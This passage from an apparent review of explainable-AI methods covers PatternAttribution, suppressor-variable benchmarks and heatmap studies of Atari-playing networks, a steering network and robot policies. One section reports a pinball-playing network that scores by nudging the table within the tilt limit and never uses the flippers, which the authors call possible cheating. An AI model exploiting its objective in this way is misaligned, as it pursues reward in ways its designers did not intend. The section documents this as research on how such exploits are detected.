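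They estimate a pattern for every unit from the training data. PatternNet then runs the usual backward pass with the patterns $a$ in place of the weights $w$ to produce a picture of the signal. PatternAttribution instead uses the product $w_ja_j$ for each input to produce a heatmap. For the two electrodes, the products are $1\times1=1$ and $-1\times0=0$, so $x_1$ receives all the attribution at every noise level.

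Rectified units need an adjustment. Such a unit outputs zero whenever its sum $y=w^{\top}x$ is negative, so its weights only have to cancel the noise in inputs that make the sum positive. Kindermans and colleagues estimate a separate pattern for these inputs:

$$a_+=\frac{\mathbb{E}_+[xy]-\mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{w^{\top}\mathbb{E}_+[xy]-w^{\top}\mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_+$ is the average over inputs with a positive sum.

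They tested the patterns on VGG-16. For each unit, they subtracted the estimated signal from the input and measured how well the remainder could still predict the unit's sum. A good estimate should leave a remainder that predicts it poorly. In the higher layers, estimates based on the weights were hardly better than random directions, while the learned patterns removed much more of the signal. This suggests that the weights of a real network serve largely to cancel distractors.

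In a pixel flipping test, the network's confidence fell fastest with PatternAttribution's ranking. Without the adjustment for rectified units, the patterns did worse than every ranking except a random one, even though they solve the two-electrode example perfectly. The test is an odd choice here because removing a suppressor also lowers confidence, so a method that correctly ignores suppressors could score lower.

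The guarantee for linear models covers only a single layer. Suppose a network calculates $h_1=x_1+x_2$ and $h_2=x_2$, and outputs $h_1-2h_2$, which still equals $x_1-x_2$. If the signal and noise have equal variance, the output's pattern correctly gives all the credit to $h_1$. But $h_1$ contains twice as much noise as signal, and its own pattern is 0.6 for $x_1$ and 0.4 for $x_2$. Both methods therefore give the suppressor 40 per cent of the credit.

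### Tests with suppressor variables

The first tests for this problem across many explanation methods used artificial data, where researchers know which inputs carry the signal. According to *XAI-TRIS* (2023), popular methods wrongly gave suppressors significant importance in the experiments in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), even with linear models.

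In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the results mathematically for two inputs. One contained the class plus noise, and the other contained only noise correlated with the first. The table applies their formulas to one of their settings, with a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5.

| Measure | Informative input | Suppressor |
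|---|---|---|
| Weight, which is also the gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Increase in squared error after removal | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Increase in squared error after shuffling | 1.91 | 0.51 |

The second row is a simple form of pixel flipping, so the usual check on a heatmap would confirm that the suppressor matters. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients also assigned it importance, while PatternAttribution and the pattern of Haufe and colleagues assigned it none. The methods that succeeded all used the correlations in the training data. A method that uses only the model cannot distinguish a signal from the noise the model cancels.

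Counterfactual explanations look for a change to the input that would alter the prediction. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that this change may involve a suppressor, and altering a suppressor in the real world has no effect on the outcome. A patient who acted on such an explanation could change the model's prediction without changing the disease.

These results depend on how Wilming and colleagues define importance. They count an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the answer by itself. Suppose the answer is "yes" when two inputs have the same sign and "no" otherwise. If the signs are random, neither input alone reveals anything about the answer, but the two together determine it. Under this definition, crediting either input would be an error. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only a linear problem and that interacting inputs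 need a clearer definition of importance.

*XAI-TRIS* covers non-linear problems. Its images contain Tetris shapes in known positions against correlated backgrounds. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) used it to test PatternLocal, which fits a linear model around one input, as LIME does, and then converts that model's weights into a pattern. PatternLocal consistently did better than other methods and assigned less importance to irrelevant pixels. Haufe also helped create the benchmark, so a test on another group's data would be more convincing.

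Studies of photographs and brain scans have both found problems with explanation methods. *Feature salience* (2026), which includes studies of watermarks and image lightness, concludes that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out, not on how informative it is. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) reports that common tools fail systematically and calls for validation designed for brain images.

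Brain researchers now routinely convert the weights of linear models into patterns. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses a function from a software toolbox to do this, and *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies the conversion to connections between brain areas.

Researchers still use relevance propagation for deep networks. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) applies a version for transformers to EEG foundation models, large networks intended as a basis for many EEG tasks. It presents the heatmaps as a way to check experiments and find new hypotheses about the brain, but describes them as ambiguous and limited by the quality of the models. Someone who finds an unexpected region in such a map could first check whether its activity correlates with the predicted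 variable. If it does not, the region may be a suppressor or may matter only in combination with others, and an experiment would have to determine which.

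## Atari games and road driving: explaining networks that choose actions

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A network that plays it, such as a deep Q-network (DQN), looks much like an image classifier. It receives the last four frames as small greyscale pictures, so that it has information about motion, and passes them through a few convolutional and fully connected layers. Instead of a score for each class, it produces a value for each action, such as "left" or "right", and the program takes the action with the highest value. The value estimates the total future reward. In training, the network learns to satisfy

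$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

where $s$ is the current state of the game, $a$ the action, $r$ the immediate reward, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ were 0.9, a point that arrived ten steps later would count for about 0.35.

Unlike in image classification, each action in a game changes the next frame. A heatmap of a single frame therefore can't show a strategy that takes many frames to carry out. In Breakout, for example, it may highlight the left side of the wall, but it can't show that the network will keep sending the ball there until it breaks through.

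Lapuschkin and colleagues, in the study that also covered horse photographs, found that a trained network usually gives different actions similar values. If "left" has a value of 10.0 and "right" 9.9, a method that divides up the 10.0 mostly explains why the game is going well rather than why the network chose "left", which depends on the 0.1 difference.

### Grouping the states of a game

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) looked for the network's plan in its internal states. They recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer for each of 120,000 game states and mapped them with t-SNE, which places similar lists of numbers close together. They coloured the points by features such as the ball's position and drew arrows to show how play moved between groups of points.

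In Breakout, three groups of states corresponded to digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall. Play stayed in these groups until the tunnel was finished, then moved to other groups, in which the ball mostly bounced above the bricks and scored quickly. One group contained only states in which a bug in the game software had let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states high values, as it did states with a finished tunnel, which suggests that it represented what was likely to happen next and not just what was on the screen.

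The maps also revealed weaknesses. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the network scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for expert players. The player has to rescue divers, but the network's values did not rise when a diver was available or on board. Shooting enemies brings points immediately, while the large reward for divers comes only after the player collects six.

The groups depend on human interpretation, and consecutive frames look alike, so a map of the raw pixels might show some of them too. Zahavy and colleagues also built an automatic version and used it to predict when a game would go badly. Excluding the games it flagged raised the average score by 36 per cent in Breakout, 20 per cent in Seaquest and 4.7 per cent in Pacman, which shows that the groups contain information about performance. They present this as a way to hand control to a human operator, but they only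 removed the flagged games from the average and did not test whether an operator could have saved them.

### Blurring the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used a perturbation method on a different kind of network. It had two outputs, a policy (a probability for each action) and a value (an estimate of future reward), and an LSTM that carried memory from frame to frame. They blurred a small area of the current frame $I_t$ around position $(i,j)$:

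$$\Phi(I_t,i,j)=I_t\odot(1-M)+A(I_t)\odot M$$

$A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the frame and $M$ is a soft spot, close to 1 at its centre and falling towards 0 around it. Blurring the ball makes its position uncertain without adding a grey square to the game. The score for each position is half the squared change in the output:

$$S_\pi=\tfrac12\|\pi_u-\pi_u'\|^2,\qquad S_V=\tfrac12(V-V')^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the vector of the policy's action scores before the softmax, $V$ is the value, and the dash marks the result after blurring. Using every fifth pixel, both across and down, of an 80 by 80 frame requires 256 blurred copies.

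Squaring removes the direction of the change, so the heatmap doesn't show which action an object makes more likely. Using the scores instead of the probabilities gave sharper maps, but it can highlight objects that have no effect on play. If a blur raised the scores of all four actions by 1, $S_\pi$ would be 2 even though every probability would stay the same.

Greydanus and colleagues watched the heatmaps as videos. In Breakout, the value output suddenly became sensitive to the far left of the wall and stayed so until the tunnel was finished. In Space Invaders, the heatmaps highlighted individual aliens before the network shot them, which suggested that it was aiming at them rather than just firing at the group.

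Greydanus and colleagues' most surprising interpretation concerned Pong, where the network beat the built-in opponent over 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. Just before this shot, blurring the ball, or anything else except the network's own paddle, made little difference. They concluded that the network had learned a fixed series of moves that works because the opponent is entirely predictable. That is possible, but they blurred only the current frame, so the network's memory could still have supplied the ball's position. Playing against a less predictable opponent would test the explanation directly.

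The heatmaps were more clearly useful for a network that played Ms. Pac-Man badly. They showed that the network responded little to the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards and found no penalty for being caught by one.

### Planted hints

To test whether heatmaps could expose a bad strategy, Greydanus and colleagues trained networks to copy an expert's moves in Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, and added a row of pixels at the top of each frame that indicated the expert's most likely move. For control networks, these pixels had random values. All the networks matched or exceeded human scores. The researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but their heatmaps differed clearly in all three games.

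Next, 31 students watched videos of two networks playing Breakout, one that used hints and a control. They watched first without heatmaps and then with them, and were asked which network had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Control network (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Hint-reading network | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

Seven more students chose correctly after seeing the heatmaps, but 13 of the 31 still did not. About two thirds identified the hints as the first network's main cue. As in the husky study, the same people answered twice, so some of the improvement may come from repetition. The cue was also in an obvious place, outside the action of the game.

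### Pinball without flippers

Lapuschkin and colleagues found an unplanned strategy in a DQN that played Video Pinball better than people. The network steered the ball by nudging the table and never used the flippers. The game allows nudging up to a limit, after which it declares a "tilt" and penalises the player. The network nudged the ball through a passage at the top right four times to earn an extra ball, then moved it to the top left and scored there indefinitely. Relevance propagation assigned relevance to the ball, the passages and the icons that count the four passes, but none to the flippers.

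They describe this as possible cheating and point out that a real pinball table would tilt after a few strong movements, though the network did what its training objective rewarded. They also argue that someone watching the game would not easily notice that the network ignores the flippers. But anyone with a log of its actions could check directly whether it ever pressed the flipper buttons. The heatmaps are more useful for the icons, since button presses don't reveal that the network keeps track of its progress.

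For Breakout, the study measured how the heatmaps changed during training. The researchers trained six networks, saved each one 200 times, and ran all the saved versions on the same frames. For each object they calculated

$$r=\frac{\text{relevance on the object}}{\text{relevance in the frame}}\cdot\frac{\text{area of the frame}}{\text{area of the object}}$$

An object that covers 1 per cent of the screen and receives 5 per cent of the relevance has a value of 5. The ball became important first, before the networks could play even moderately well, and the paddle a little later. Relevance on the tunnel began to rise about a fifth of the way through training and levelled off at about two fifths. It never rose in a network with one fewer fully connected layer, which followed the ball but returned it only three times out of four.

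The order makes sense, because losing the ball has an immediate cost and a tunnel pays off much later. The tunnel measurement needs some care, though. A tunnel is black, and the usual rule gives black pixels no relevance, so the researchers used a different rule in the lowest layer. It divides a unit's relevance among its inputs according to the squared weights, whatever the pixels contain:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_h w_{hj}^2}R_j$$

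The filters in that layer are 8 pixels wide, so some of the relevance on the tunnel may be due to the bricks beside it. Gradient maps of the same networks did not respond to the tunnel.

The trained network could also get stuck. If it lost the ball late in a game with the paddle at the far right, it kept choosing "right" and never pressed the button for a new ball. The paddle could not move any further, so the screen did not change and the network repeated its choice. Only the random moves that the program made 10 per cent of the time got it out. Lapuschkin and colleagues attributed this failure to a lack of training examples with few bricks left.

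### Changing the game to test the story

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, objected that researchers rarely tested their interpretations of such heatmaps. They found 46 claims in 11 papers, including those by Greydanus and Zahavy. Forty claims offered an explanation of the network's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim by Zahavy and colleagues that the Seaquest network had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

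Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers change the state of the game instead of the pixels. The game itself could produce the altered frames, so they are less strange than frames with blurred or greyed-out areas. The team tested three explanations on networks they had trained, using heatmaps made from gradients, by blurring and by masking whole objects.

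| Explanation suggested by heatmaps | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The network aims at tunnels in Breakout | Moved or mirrored the bricks, in some cases with the ball and paddle | The highlighting of the tunnel changed with its position |
| The network uses the displayed score as a guide in Amidar | Reset, randomised, froze or counted down the score | Play got worse, but the heatmaps stayed similar |
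| The network recognises nearby enemies in Amidar | Moved enemies closer or further away | Almost no effect on the highlighting of enemies |

The Breakout result is evidence against the network having a general ability to aim at tunnels. The heatmap could still be right, because the network may have learned to use a tunnel in only one place. The networks that Zahavy and Greydanus studied also dug on the left.

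In the maze game Amidar, the heatmaps often highlight the score display as strongly as the player's figure. Changing the display made the network play worse, often because the player died early, so the network did depend on the score, as the heatmaps suggested. Zahavy and colleagues had suspected a similar dependence in Breakout, whose second screen differs from the first only in the score. But the Amidar heatmaps did not show how much harm each change would do. With object masking, the correlations between the change in highlighting and the change in reward were weak, at most 0.274. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, while its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four.

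The enemy test best shows why intervention is useful. In ordinary play, the blur heatmaps highlighted enemies somewhat more when they were close, with correlations between distance and highlighting from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. Something else that varies with distance during play probably caused most of the original pattern.

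Atrey and colleagues concluded that heatmaps are useful for exploring a network's behaviour but not for explaining it. Their results support this conclusion for claims about concepts such as aiming. However, they also support a narrower claim about the Amidar score, that the network's output depends on that part of the screen.

### A network that steers a car

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a convolutional network at Nvidia to turn front-camera images into steering commands. They never explicitly trained it to detect the edges of the road. Unlike the DQNs, it learned from human drivers' steering instead of a reward. The training data also included simulated views from off-centre positions, paired with commands to return the car to the middle of the lane.

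Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, then developed a heatmap fast enough to run in the test car. It works as follows:

1. Average all the feature maps in each convolutional layer, which gives one map per layer.
2. Enlarge the top map to the size of the one below.
3. Multiply the two maps cell by cell.
4. Enlarge the result and repeat down to the image.

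An area is bright in the heatmap only if every layer responds to it. The heatmaps highlighted lane markings, the lower edges of cars and, on a road without markings, the parked cars or grass along its edge. They also highlighted a construction vehicle, although the training data contained none of that kind as far as the researchers knew.

The method never uses the steering angle or the three fully connected layers that produce it, so randomising those layers would ruin the steering but leave the heatmap unchanged. The heatmap shows what the convolutional layers respond to strongly, but not whether this controls the steering.

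Bojarski and colleagues tested this by moving parts of the picture sideways. They extended the highlighted area by 30 pixels in every direction and shifted it while the rest of the picture stayed in place. Across 200 images, the median steering command changed in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as when they shifted the whole picture. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

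Shifting the pixels, like stretching the spectrograms in the speech case, is a stronger test than deleting them because it checks a prediction about the direction of the change. The 30-pixel margin makes the result less precise, since the shifted area includes much that the heatmap did not highlight. Shifting random areas of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from size. The test also used separate images, so it doesn't show how the car would behave over a drive, where each steering error changes the next image.

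### Unintended cues since 2025

Researchers still test heatmaps of game-playing networks mainly on Atari games, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on the Breakout measurements and uses relevance propagation to track networks systematically throughout training.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, changed the games, as Atrey and colleagues had done, but measured performance instead of heatmaps. Networks of several designs did much worse on simplified versions of the games they had trained on, while people did not. They attribute this to the networks' use of shortcuts. A drop in score shows that a strategy doesn't transfer, but finding the cue the networks relied on takes a further test.

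Researchers did identify the cue in an experiment with a real robot, described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026). The robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the training demonstrations, horizontal pulls occurred more often against a white background. When tested against white, the robot often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and the top book fell. It succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. The researchers used a method called Cupid to find the demonstrations that caused the failures. After they rebalanced the training data, the robot succeeded 84 per cent of the time. Cupid traces a mistake to training examples instead of pixels, which also shows what to change in the training data.

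*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) deals with similar cues, such as camera angle and lighting, in robots that follow written instructions. The problem also occurs outside images. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes language-model agents that learn to call a tool, such as a search engine or calculator, because of a cue in the task rather than because they need it. It proposes a training reward that depends on whether the tool was necessary.
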